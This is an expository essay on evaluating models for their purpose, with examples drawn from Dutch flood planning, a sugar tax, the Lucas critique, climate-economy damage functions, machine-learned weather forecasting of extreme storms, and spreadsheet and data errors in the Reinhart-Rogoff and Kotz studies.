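Fitness for purpose, unlike adequacy, comes in degrees. Some goals, such as identifying the source of a pollutant in a river, are all or nothing. Others, such as improving Illinois high school students' knowledge of world geography, allow better and worse results. For these, Parker ranks the possible achievements from the minimum acceptable to the most desirable. One model is fitter than another if using it would almost always lead to a higher-ranking achievement. A model is not fit at all if using it wouldn't reliably lead to at least the minimum.

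### Five things that must suit each other

Whether a model is adequate depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. A model that represents its target accurately can still fail because of any of the other four. In Parker's example, a mathematical model's equations describe the target very accurately but are so complex that users cannot pick out the explanation they need. Likewise, a sensitive physical model for teaching may stop working when the room vibrates.

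The way a model is used can cause trouble too. Some computer models start from conditions that scientists have estimated from data, and an idealisation in the model may amplify common errors in those estimates. The same model might predict well with a better way of estimating those conditions. Speed can also be a problem. Dutch officials and other users of the Netherlands' National Water Model have increasingly complained that it is too slow and too complex.

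Conversely, a model with inaccurate parts can be adequate if the errors cancel out, or if users correct for them, as weather forecasters do when they adjust a model's output for known biases. Evaluators therefore can't always judge a model part by part. But cancelling errors are unreliable for policy. Suppose that a model of soft drink sales exaggerates both the drop in sales when prices rise and the increase when incomes rise. It may match past sales well if prices and incomes rose together. A tax raises prices alone, so the model will overestimate how much the tax reduces sales.

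### The Rhine delta model

A Dutch study shows how modellers can evaluate a model for a stated purpose. The government wanted to secure flood protection and fresh water in the Rhine delta until the end of the century, without knowing how much the climate would change. The planners compared "adaptation pathways", which are sequences of measures taken over time. Even a short list of measures produces many pathways. As an illustration, if planners could choose one of five measures at each of four dates, there would be 5⁴ = 625 pathways, and testing each under ten climate scenarios would take 6,250 runs. If each run took a day, the testing would take 17 years, but the programme for narrowing down the decision lasted five years.

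Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014), in *Fit for purpose?*, therefore built a fast, simplified model to screen and rank the options, on the understanding that a complex model could supply more detail later. They evaluated it by asking closed questions that reflected the accuracy they needed. According to Parker, the evaluation covered:

- whether the model included the relevant variables and ran fast enough to explore many options;
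- whether, for past years, its water distribution module placed the levels of key lakes on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins;
- how its results compared with those of more complex models;
- whether changes to the model, such as different dikes, altered flood damage by amounts that experts and stakeholders found plausible.

They also praised the model as transparent and easy to adapt, which would help them explore options with stakeholders. The answer to each of their questions was yes, and they concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking.

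The lake test was well chosen, because an error in the predicted water level matters little if the prediction is on the correct side of the threshold. But nobody could test the model's long-term predictions directly, since at most one of the climate scenarios will happen. The plausibility test is weaker, because the experts may have shared the modellers' assumptions.

Parker points out that Haasnoot's team did not explain why passing all these tests was enough. A model can pass tests like these and still rank the options wrongly. Suppose higher dikes would actually prevent €100 million of damage a year, and a wider river bed €90 million. If the model overestimates both by 30%, the dikes still come first. If it overestimates only the benefit of the wider river bed by 30%, that benefit becomes €117 million and the option ranks ahead of the dikes. Experts might find either €90 million or €117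 million plausible for the wider river bed.

Bayesian reasoning, which Parker suggests as a possible aid, makes the missing step clearer. Suppose that an adequate model would pass a certain test 95% of the time and an inadequate one 60% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Starting from even odds, passing three independent tests of this kind raises the probability of adequacy to about 80%. If all three tests depend on the same experts' expectations, they may be little more informative than one test, and passing one raises the probability only to about 61%. An evaluator who adds up passes has to explain how independent the tests are and how likely an inadequate model would be to pass them.

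Using a detailed model afterwards can expose a poor option that survived the screening, but a good option that the fast model discarded may never reach the detailed model. *Anticipating change* (Haasnoot, 2013), the thesis behind this work, reports that the Dutch Delta Programme adopted the approach in its planning. This shows that planners found the approach useful, but not that the model ranked the options correctly.

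### From a vague request to a stated purpose

Nicolaidis Lindqvist, Collste and colleagues, in *All models are wrong, some are useful… but how do you know?*, find broad agreement among scholars that models should be fit for purpose, but considerable ambiguity about what that means. Requests from governments are often just as ambiguous. A minister who asks officials to "model the effect of a sugar tax" might want to know about revenue, sales of soft drinks, sugar consumption or obesity, and a model that is adequate for one of these may be useless for another.

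Officials can make the request testable by writing down what the model has to do. For an invented tax, the statement might look like this:

| Part | Stated purpose | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A tax of 20 cents a litre on drinks with over 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml | Ignoring manufacturers who change recipes to avoid the tax |
| Quantity | Average daily sugar from all food and drink at ages 11 to 18, compared with no tax | Counting only the taxed drinks |
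| Accuracy | Predicting correctly whether the fall is at least 3 grams, in nine out of ten uses of this kind | Treating a close fit to past sales as success |
| Time span | Two years after the tax begins | Relying on shoppers' reactions in the first few weeks |
| Users and method | Ministry analysts, with purchase data they already receive, within a month | Choosing a model that only its builders can run |
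| Cost of error | Higher prices for no benefit if the tax fails; worse health if ministers wrongly reject it | Setting the required success rate arbitrarily |

Whether a model is adequate can depend solely on which quantity it predicts. Suppose teenagers get 25 grams of sugar a day from the taxed drinks, the tax raises prices by 15%, and purchases fall by 1.2% for each 1% rise in price. Purchases then fall by 18%, which removes 4.5 grams of sugar a day. But teenagers may buy more sweets instead. If these replace more than a third of the lost sugar, total intake falls by less than 3 grams and the tax misses its target. A model of drink sales could predict the 4.5 grams exactly and still be inadequate for this decision, though it might be very good for predicting revenue.

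The required accuracy depends on how close the prediction is to the threshold, as in the storm surge example. An error of 2 grams wouldn't change the decision if the model predicts a fall of 8 grams, but it could if the model predicts 3.6. Officials also have to define "uses of this kind", for instance as similar taxes in comparable countries. Nobody can observe what teenagers would have eaten without the tax, so officials should agree in advance on a comparison, such as a similar region that has no tax.

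The success rate required should depend on how much harm an error would do. Deciding which error is worse is partly a value judgement, so modellers should not make it alone. Officials should also write the statement before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever purpose the model already meets.

### Objections to judging models by purpose

One worry is that the standard is too demanding, because evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model meets it. Parker (2024), in the handbook chapter *Model Evaluation*, accepts that confident conclusions are sometimes hard to reach, for instance when observations are limited or a model is too opaque to inspect. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded that evaluators of climate models should give up on adequacy for purpose and ask instead whether the results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have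 no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve than predicting the climate within set margins of error.

This is a good reply. Officials who cannot show that a model is adequate for one purpose can look for an easier purpose that would still help. But an easier purpose supports a more limited decision. Knowing that a tax might reduce sugar consumption by 3 grams a day would justify a trial more readily than it would justify a health budget that depends on the reduction.

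Critics might also complain that, on this view, users' mistakes count against an excellent model. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only for those uses, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method or the working conditions. This distinction helps a ministry decide what to fix, but it does not make the present results any safer to use.

A related concern is that convenience will count as much as accuracy. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many scientific purposes, and that accurate representation can itself be a purpose, but she denies that such models are always the best tool. Faster computers will remove some practical limits, though some models will still be too complicated for people to understand.

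Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the adequacy-for-purpose view to data. They regard data as representations that people produce through inquiry and should evaluate for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the people who generate data are often separate from those who use them, and that this can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good tool for evaluation. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes.

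Wallis's argument is about models of data, but a similar difficulty arises with policy models. A market research firm might collect purchase data to help shops manage their stock, and combine sweetened and unsweetened drinks because shops do not need the distinction. The firm could not have checked whether the data suited a tax nobody had yet proposed. The ministry knows what it needs the data for but may not know how the firm processed them. It can still judge whether they are adequate, provided the firm keeps a record of what it did and shares it.

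### "The best available model"

The best available model can still be inadequate, because an adequate model must meet a minimum standard. Officials sometimes defend a model as the best available when they cannot show that it meets that standard. Suppose the ministry has decided that it can accept at most one wrong prediction in ten, and that three models of the sugar tax would correctly predict whether the reduction reaches 3 grams in 55%, 60% and 70% of similar cases. The third model is the best, but it would be wrong in three cases out of ten.

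The argument has some force, because the government has to decide either way. If it rejects the model, it will rely on something else, such as expert opinion or the results of a tax in a neighbouring country, which may be less reliable. This is a reason to compare the model with those alternatives as well as with other models, but not to treat the prediction as if it had met the original standard.

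A model can be good enough if it is better than the alternatives, provided that improvement was the purpose. Parker mentions that forecasters may have the more modest goal of improving on their current performance. A ministry could likewise ask only for a model that predicts the effects of drink taxes better than its present method does. It would then need evidence of that improvement, and ministers would need to know that the model might still be wrong three times in ten.

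## Separating tested theory from assumptions and fitted numbers

Evidence that a model is usually right comes from the past, and a policy changes the conditions that produced that evidence. For example, a model that predicted drink sales well before a tax may predict them badly afterwards. *Mathematical models* (Morton, 1993) argues that the contrast between models and theories matters for public policy, and focuses on how a mathematical model explains just one aspect of the data. If a policy changes some other aspect, the model's good fit is a poor guide to what will happen.

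The invented device in Morton's earlier paper shows how this can go wrong. For inputs 1 to 4, the third output was always 2. A modeller could reasonably write that 2 into the formula as a constant, leaving only one number to fit, and the simpler formula would match all the data. Morton then extends the table to inputs 5 to 8, for which the third output is 4. The simpler formula fails there, whatever value the modeller gives its one parameter. Morton's own formula still works if the modeller refits A and B, and it still guarantees that the second output is larger than the third. From the first four inputs alone, nobody could have known whether the 2 was a true constant or would change over a wider range.

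A policy often takes a model's inputs outside the range of its data, for example by raising inflation, a tax or the price of carbon. Tested theory gives some protection against error there, because scientists have tested it in conditions that the model's data do not cover.

### The Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published nearly a century of British data showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar relationship between unemployment and price inflation, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in a 1976 paper that such relationships can stop holding when policy changes, because people take the new policy into account.

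A small invented economy shows the mechanism. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Unemployment falls below 5% only when prices rise faster than people expected. For instance, firms may take higher prices for higher demand and hire more workers. If people have expected 2% inflation for decades, the equation reduces to

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

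An economist who fits a line to those decades will find exactly this relationship, and will predict that 6% inflation brings unemployment down to 3%. In the first year, it does:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Government returns to 2% | 6% | 2% | 7% |

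After people adjust, the country has three times its former inflation and the same unemployment as before. Returning inflation to its old rate raises unemployment to 7% until expectations fall. To hold unemployment at 3%, the government would have to keep inflation four points above what people expect. If people expect each year's inflation to match the last, inflation would have to be 6% the first year, 10% the next and 14% the year after.

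More data from the old period would have allowed a more precise estimate of the fitted line. But expected inflation would still have been 2% in every observation, so its effect could not have been separated from the rest of the constant 6.

In 1969, US unemployment averaged 3.5% and consumer prices rose by about 5.5%. In 1975, unemployment averaged 8.5% and prices rose by about 9%. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled in between, which by itself would raise both inflation and unemployment, so this was not a clean test. The better evidence is that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted beforehand that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would break down, as *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. They reasoned from what individual workers and firms would do if they came to expect inflation.

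The equation with expectations is more durable than the fitted line, but its 0.5 is also a fitted number. Lucas compared 18 countries in 1973 and found that in Argentina and Paraguay, where total spending was very erratic, a surge in spending raised prices but barely raised output. People there had apparently learned not to mistake inflation for higher demand for their own products. A government that made inflation erratic could therefore make the 0.5 inaccurate too.

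The economist Christopher Sims replied to Lucas that real changes of regime are rare and that most policy decisions are ordinary moves within a pattern people already know. This is a fair limit on the critique. A central bank that raises interest rates by a quarter of a point, as it has done many times, can learn a good deal from the earlier increases. The critique still applies to a change such as abandoning an inflation target, where a government can learn little from past experience.

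### Models with and without gears

*Gears vs Behavior* describes the same problem using a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of observations, and the winning algorithm is extremely accurate. But it contains no information about what is in the box, so it has no basis for predicting what the wheel will do if someone uses a motor to turn the crank faster than any person could, or throws a switch that disconnects the gears.

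The essay calls a model "gears-level" if looking inside the system could prove the model wrong even when it predicts all the outward behaviour correctly. Scientists more often call such models mechanistic. Models that only link inputs to outputs are purely behavioural. The definition helps officials because it suggests a test they can run before the policy's results are in. For example, if a model implies that inflation lowers unemployment by surprising people, economists can ask people what inflation they expect.

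In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases. A table of how often each face came up would predict further rolls well. In 1979 the physicist Edwin Jaynes instead started from how dice are made. The last cut is hard to get exactly even, and faces with more pips have slightly less material. He concluded that all the bias in the white die came from a slightly short axis between the 3 and 4 faces and a centre of mass shifted by the pips. Anyone who found the die could check the short axis with calipers. His account also implies that filling in the pips would remove part of the bias, which nobody could work out from the table alone.

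According to the essay *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, a mechanistic model takes more work to build than a fitted one, but that work is useful again each time conditions change. The essay describes an experiment in which groups adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. By trial and error they often found the best settings, but they hardly improved at predicting how other settings would perform. Trial and error is enough if the wheel and ramp stay the same. Likewise, a hospital forecasting next week's admissions may need only a good fit to recent weeks, whereas a government about to close schools for the first time needs to know how children pass on the disease.

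The same essay warns against discarding knowledge just because no one can explain why it works. People in South America had long prepared manioc, a root crop, using slow steps that had no obvious purpose but removed cyanide. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without these steps, and people who ate it for years fell ill. A tradition, like a fitted curve, can be a reliable guide as long as people keep to the conditions in which it developed.

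A model can also include a mechanism that nobody has tested. After Lucas, macroeconomists built models from the choices of individual households and firms, which *Gears vs Behavior* presents as a move to gears-level models. Economists still had to assume many of the gears. They supplied each household's utility function, and they often replaced millions of households with a single typical one. Many models in use before the 2008 financial crisis had no banks that could fail.

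### Tested laws in untested places

Even a tested law may determine less of a model than it seems to. Beven observes in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* that hydrologists all accept the conservation of mass, yet nobody can measure the water in a river catchment of any useful size accurately enough to demonstrate it there. The law requires that water entering the catchment either leaves or stays, but it doesn't determine how fast the water moves through a particular hillside. That depends on soil, roots and slope, which modellers represent with coefficients that they mostly have to fit.

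For example, modellers used a standard equation for pesticides in soil, in which the dissolved chemical moves with the average flow of water and spreads out around it. The equation gave good predictions for columns of uniform material in the laboratory. It also implied that pesticides that cling strongly to soil would stay near the surface, and soil samples from the field seemed to confirm this, with concentrations falling rapidly with depth. Then researchers began to find the same pesticides in drains, streams and deep groundwater. During rain, some water runs quickly through cracks and large pores, carrying small amounts of pesticide with it. The equation left out these routes because it used only the average flow, and only frequent, expensive sampling during storms would have revealed them.

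Scientists at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, had already described flow through such channels in 1882. The equation rested on sound principles, but a regulator would have done better to ask whether anyone had tested it in structured field soil, during storms, for the small quantities that matter in drinking water.

Beven also notes that modellers often take parameter values from earlier publications, which can make fitted numbers look like measured ones. The publication may not make clear how a value was obtained. If it was calibrated, it worked in combination with the other parameters in the original model and at the original site, so it can give poor results in a new model even when the source is respectable.

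### A climate–economy model in four parts

Models that combine the climate with the economy have parts ranging from physics to moral judgement. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed and for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Governments use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The models calculate how much heat the carbon dioxide traps, how much that heat raises temperatures, what economic losses the warming causes, and what those future losses are worth today.

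The first step rests on radiation physics. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation at particular wavelengths, which physicists have measured in laboratories and can explain with quantum mechanics. In simplified form,

F = 3.9 × log₂(C/C₀)

where F is the extra heating in watts per square metre, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation. Each doubling adds about 3.9 watts. The formula summarises much more detailed calculations, and its coefficient is uncertain by roughly a tenth, but no carbon tax will change how a molecule absorbs infrared light. For this step, the Lucas critique has no force.

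Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It equals 3.9/λ, where λ is the extra heat that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. If nothing but temperature changed, λ would be about 3.2 and sensitivity about 1.2°C. But warming also increases water vapour, melts ice and alters clouds, which together lower λ to about 1.3 and raise sensitivity to 3°C. If an error about clouds meant that λ was just 0.3 lower, sensitivity would be 3.9°C.

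Clouds are also where climate models depend most on fitted numbers. Beven describes a Hadley Centre model from around 2000 whose atmospheric grid cells each covered 2.5 by 3.75 degrees, or about 280 by 420 kilometres at the equator. Newer models have finer grids, but most clouds are still smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their combined effect with approximate formulas and adjust the parameters. NCSE's *Which came first misconception or its exploitation* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who complained in 2007 that climate models are full of "fudge factors that are fitted to the existing climate". Dyson saw no reason why these would still work in air with more carbon dioxide.

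NCSE, an American organisation that defends science education, disputes Dyson's argument. His worry amounts to the Lucas critique applied to clouds, where it is reasonable. It does not apply to the radiation physics, and it leaves out evidence from climates unlike today's. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combined studies of individual processes with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from ancient climates, including ice ages, when carbon dioxide levels were very different. It concluded that climate sensitivity is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C. This range is still an estimate, but it no longer depends on models tuned to the present climate.

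### Losses at three and six degrees

The next part is the damage function, which gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming. In DICE-2023, the version that Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, it is

loss = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since before industrialisation. In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a rival:

loss = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

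| Warming | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion a year, the two functions differ by about $0.2 trillion at 3°C and by more than $37 trillion at 6°C. Modern economies have experienced only about 1.5°C of warming, and at that level the difference is too small to detect among everything else that affects output.

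Weitzman took the squared term from an earlier version of Nordhaus's function, so the close agreement at 3°C is not independent confirmation. He added the last term so that 6°C of warming would halve output. Neither he nor Nordhaus had data from a world 6°C warmer. Weitzman argued that such a world would be so unlike ours that the loss of about 8% implied by Nordhaus's earlier function seemed implausibly small.

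Of the 3.1% loss that DICE gives for 3°C of warming, about 1.6 points come from a synthesis of published estimates. Barrage and Nordhaus added 1 point for tipping points such as thawing permafrost, using results from another modelling study, and 0.5 points, based on judgement, for impacts that the other figures omit. They state these additions openly. DICE then scales the total with the square of the temperature to get the loss at other levels of warming, but no theory requires the exponent to be 2. With an exponent of 3 and the same loss at 3°C, the loss at 6°C would be 25%.

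Other economists estimate damages from the effects of past weather, for example by comparing a country's growth in hot and cool years. Nature retracted a prominent estimate of this kind, by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, in December 2025. Even with perfect data, the method is subject to the Lucas critique. Farmers cannot switch crops in time when one hot summer hits, but they probably will after twenty, so the fitted relationship may exaggerate the losses. It may also understate them, because farmers can pump groundwater through one drought but may run out if droughts keep recurring.

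Finally, a discount rate converts future losses into present values. Economists often calculate it as

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is how much less a government values people's welfare merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, giving a discount rate of 1.4%. With ρ = 1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, the rate is 4%. A loss of $1 trillion in a hundred years is then worth about $20 billion today, compared with about $250 billion at Stern's rate.

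Forecasts of economic growth can turn out wrong. Some economists also infer the discount rate from investors' returns, which can be measured, but choosing to treat future generations as investors treat their own money is a moral decision that no data could show to be mistaken. The discount rate has a large effect on the results. In 2021 the US government ran the same set of models with rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%, and estimated the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $14, $51 and $76 respectively.

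### Whether a doubtful number is better than none

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2013 article that these models are "close to useless" for analysing climate policy. He said that modellers choose the discount rate more or less as they like, and that their damage functions have no theoretical or empirical foundation. He also said the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to act. He worried most that they create an impression of knowledge and precision that nobody has.

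*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar complaint about a report on the economic effects of warming that presented its computing power and the amount of data it generated as evidence of scientific legitimacy. The complaint is sound, because running a model a million times with an assumed damage function shows very precisely what the assumption implies but provides no evidence that it is true.

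Modellers reply that a decision needs some number. A government that sets fuel standards has to weigh the cost of better engines against the benefit of lower emissions, and leaving out the benefit in effect sets it at zero. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, an American federal court, reached this conclusion in 2007. The highway safety agency had assigned no value to reduced carbon emissions when it set fuel standards for light trucks, arguing that the estimates varied too widely. The court rejected this argument because the value was "certainly not zero". In 2017 the economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended using the models in American rule-making on similar practical grounds, while agreeing that the models needed considerable improvement.

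The reply shows that a government needs a number, but not that the number should come from DICE. Pindyck proposed asking experts how likely they think a catastrophic outcome is and what it would take to avoid one. Their answers would also contain assumptions, which would be harder to inspect than those in an equation. A critic can at least replace an explicit damage function, as Weitzman did. But Pindyck is right about the range of warming that matters most. If the case for a policy depends on avoiding 6°C of warming, a single figure from either function mostly reflects what its author assumed.

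### Weather forecasts without equations

Machine-learned weather models test whether a model can predict behaviour without representing the mechanism, and they do so more directly than economics can, because forecasters can check predictions against new weather every day. A conventional forecast solves equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. A machine-learned model without these equations learns from decades of past weather to predict the next few hours from the present state, and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead.

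These models forecast very well. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, beat the best physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. The Centre added a machine-learned ensemble to its regular forecasting in 2025. The models can make useful predictions without explicit theory partly because most of their training data come from reanalyses, in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, so they benefit from the equations indirectly.

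The harder test is a storm stronger than any in the training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, where "gray swans" are extreme events that are possible but so rare that they are missing from the record. They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, including one with all the data and one without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. They then tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

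The version trained on data without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately and underestimated their strength. Yet it forecast global weather about as accurately as the other versions, so a forecasting agency that looked only at average scores would not have noticed the failure.

Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, so the model had applied something it learned elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found a similar result for the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought twice the highest rainfall for that region in the training data, yet GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. They attribute this to similar storms from other regions in the training data, and found no sign that the model had extrapolated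 from weaker storms.

A later comparison, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), covered more kinds of weather. It tested GraphCast and two other families of learned models against the European Centre's physics-based forecast. The learned models had larger errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. They underestimated temperatures during record heat, and the error grew as records were broken by wider margins. We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned the range of past weather along with the rules behind it.

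FourCastNet dates from 2022, and newer models may do better. Google DeepMind's cyclone model performed very well in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, but its developers had trained it on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including strong ones, so its success does not show whether such models can extrapolate. Physics-based models also have fitted parts, and their coarse grids often make intense cyclones too weak. Their advantage is that the physical equations they use hold in record storms as well as mild ones.

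A government's choice of model depends on the task. A learned model may predict next week's rain better, but engineers setting the height of a sea wall for 2080 need to know about storms outside the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) propose producing such storms by making small changes to the starting conditions of real ones. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022 until it took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American east coast in 2012, and reached a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms in emergency planning and insurance. Since nobody has observed the altered storm, planners would be relying on the weather model to be accurate outside the record.

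Modelers can also combine a learned model with a physics-based one. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast learned model to help choose which simulations of a physics-based climate model to continue. The physics-based model then generates the extreme events, so the main effect of poor choices is wasted computing time.

### Sorting the parts

In *Why Mathematical Models of Public Policy Issues Often Don't Work*, Andersen (1981) argued that complex models of social processes necessarily rest on five classes of assumptions, at least two of which come from a priori or theoretical arguments rather than strictly empirical ones. By "theoretical" he means roughly the opposite of tested theory: reasoning that nobody has checked against data. He concluded that forecasts from such models are not admissible as evidence in a political debate.

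His conclusion is too strict. People who argue without a model also make untested assumptions, usually without writing them down, so excluding models would leave the debate with no fewer assumptions and less chance of finding them. But Andersen is right that a forecast cannot be more empirical than the parts it depends on. Officials can act on this by asking the modellers to put each part into one of four classes:

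- a tested law has held across many cases, including conditions like those the policy would create;
- a measured quantity comes from observations made independently of the model;
- a fitted number is one that somebody chose to make the output match data;
- an assumed part rests on argument, convenience or a value judgement.

A fitted part of a model becomes an assumption when it is used far outside the range of its data. For example, a damage function fitted to 1.5°C of warming is an assumption at 6°C. A value taken from another publication counts as fitted if it was calibrated there. Officials should also ask whether the policy could change each part of the model, since a measured quantity may be accurate today but out of date once people respond to the policy.

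| Part of a model | Class | What could change under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of infrared radiation by carbon dioxide | Tested law | Nothing |
| Conservation of mass in a river catchment | Tested law | Not the law, but the routes the water takes |
| Expected inflation today | Measured, by surveys | People revise it when they notice the new policy |
| Effect of surprise inflation on unemployment | Fitted | Firms and workers may stop mistaking inflation for demand |
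| Cloud formulas in a climate model | Fitted, with some checks against past climates | Clouds may respond differently in a warmer world |
| A machine-learned weather model | Fitted throughout | Warming brings weather outside the training data |
| Economic loss at 3°C | Partly fitted, partly assumed | People adapt, or run out of ways to adapt |
| Economic loss at 6°C | Assumed | Unknown |
| Weight given to future generations | Assumed, as a value judgement | A new government may choose differently |

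## Getting the data, code and assumptions checked

Once officials know which parts of a model are measured, fitted or assumed, they still need to find out whether the modellers put those parts together correctly. A measured quantity may contain a typing error, and a computer program may not calculate what the published equations describe. Three checks catch many of these mistakes:

- whether the data are right, which means comparing them with their original source and with other records of the same thing;
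- whether the code does what the equations say;
- whether someone else can get the same result from the same data and method, in which case researchers call the result reproducible.

For the second check, a tester can run cases with known answers. The epidemic formula R = (1 + κrT)^(1/κ) gives 2.00 when r = 0.2 per day, T = 5 days and κ = 1, and it gives 1 whenever the growth rate r is zero. A program that mistakenly converted the delay T into weeks would return 1.14 in the first case but would still return 1 for zero growth, so passing one test is weak evidence that the code is right.

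A result can also pass one of the three checks and fail another.

### Public debt and a spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted data from 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to annual economic output. For 1946 to 2009, they reported average growth of about 3% to 4% a year at lower debt levels, but −0.1% when debt exceeded 90% of output. Many governments were then deciding whether to cut spending after the financial crisis. The US House of Representatives passed a budget plan by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan that cited their paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited their work.

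Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result and repeatedly failed. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his professor Robert Pollin at first assumed that the student was wrong. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but without specifying which series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, which explained the difference. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, identified four problems:

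- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The calculation omitted several high-debt years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without explanation. New Zealand's economy grew by about 5% a year on average in its four omitted years.
- Each country counted once, however many years it had spent above 90%. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 British years with average growth of 2.4%.
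- Someone copied New Zealand's −7.6% into the summary sheet as −7.9%.

They also recalculated average growth above 90% with different combinations of these problems:

| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Wrong formula only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Counting each country once only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years, and counting each country once | 0.3% |
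| The same two, and the wrong formula | 0.0% |
| All four | −0.1% |

Most of the error in the −0.1% average came from omitting years and counting each country once, which together left a single year, at −7.6%, to represent New Zealand. New Zealand's average over all five of its high-debt years is 2.6%, and using that figure instead raises the seven-country average by about 1.5 percentage points. The wrong Excel formula alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points, although the World Economic Forum guide attributed the −0.1% to that basic error and many people remember the case that way.

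A colleague who checked only the formulas and the copying would have corrected the result to 0.3%, which still looks like a collapse in growth. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere, since neighbouring years tend to be alike. The weighting is an assumption that people can reasonably dispute, so readers needed to know about it.

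The corrected figures still show slower growth when debt is above 90% of GDP, at 2.2% compared with 3.2% in the group just below, but no sudden drop to zero. Checking the calculation cannot establish that debt slows growth, because recessions also increase debt by reducing tax revenue and raising public spending.

### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

The retracted study of climate damage by Kotz and colleagues, which Nature published in April 2024, had a different kind of error. It estimated that climate change would make the world economy 19% smaller by mid-century than it would otherwise be. With high emissions, the loss would reach about 62% by 2100, roughly three times as much as in similar earlier studies.

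In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study for the damage function in its long-term climate scenarios. NGFS (2024) reported that estimated losses rose significantly as a result. According to the news agency AFP, the study also informed policy at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US government.

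Three American researchers, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, repeated the analysis leaving out one country at a time. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that most of these omissions made little difference. Leaving out Uzbekistan, however, reduced the projected loss from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050. The researchers then looked at the Uzbek data, which showed the economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures for the country over the past 40 years range from a fall of 0.2% to growth of 7.7%. The researchers published their critique in August 2025 as *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025).

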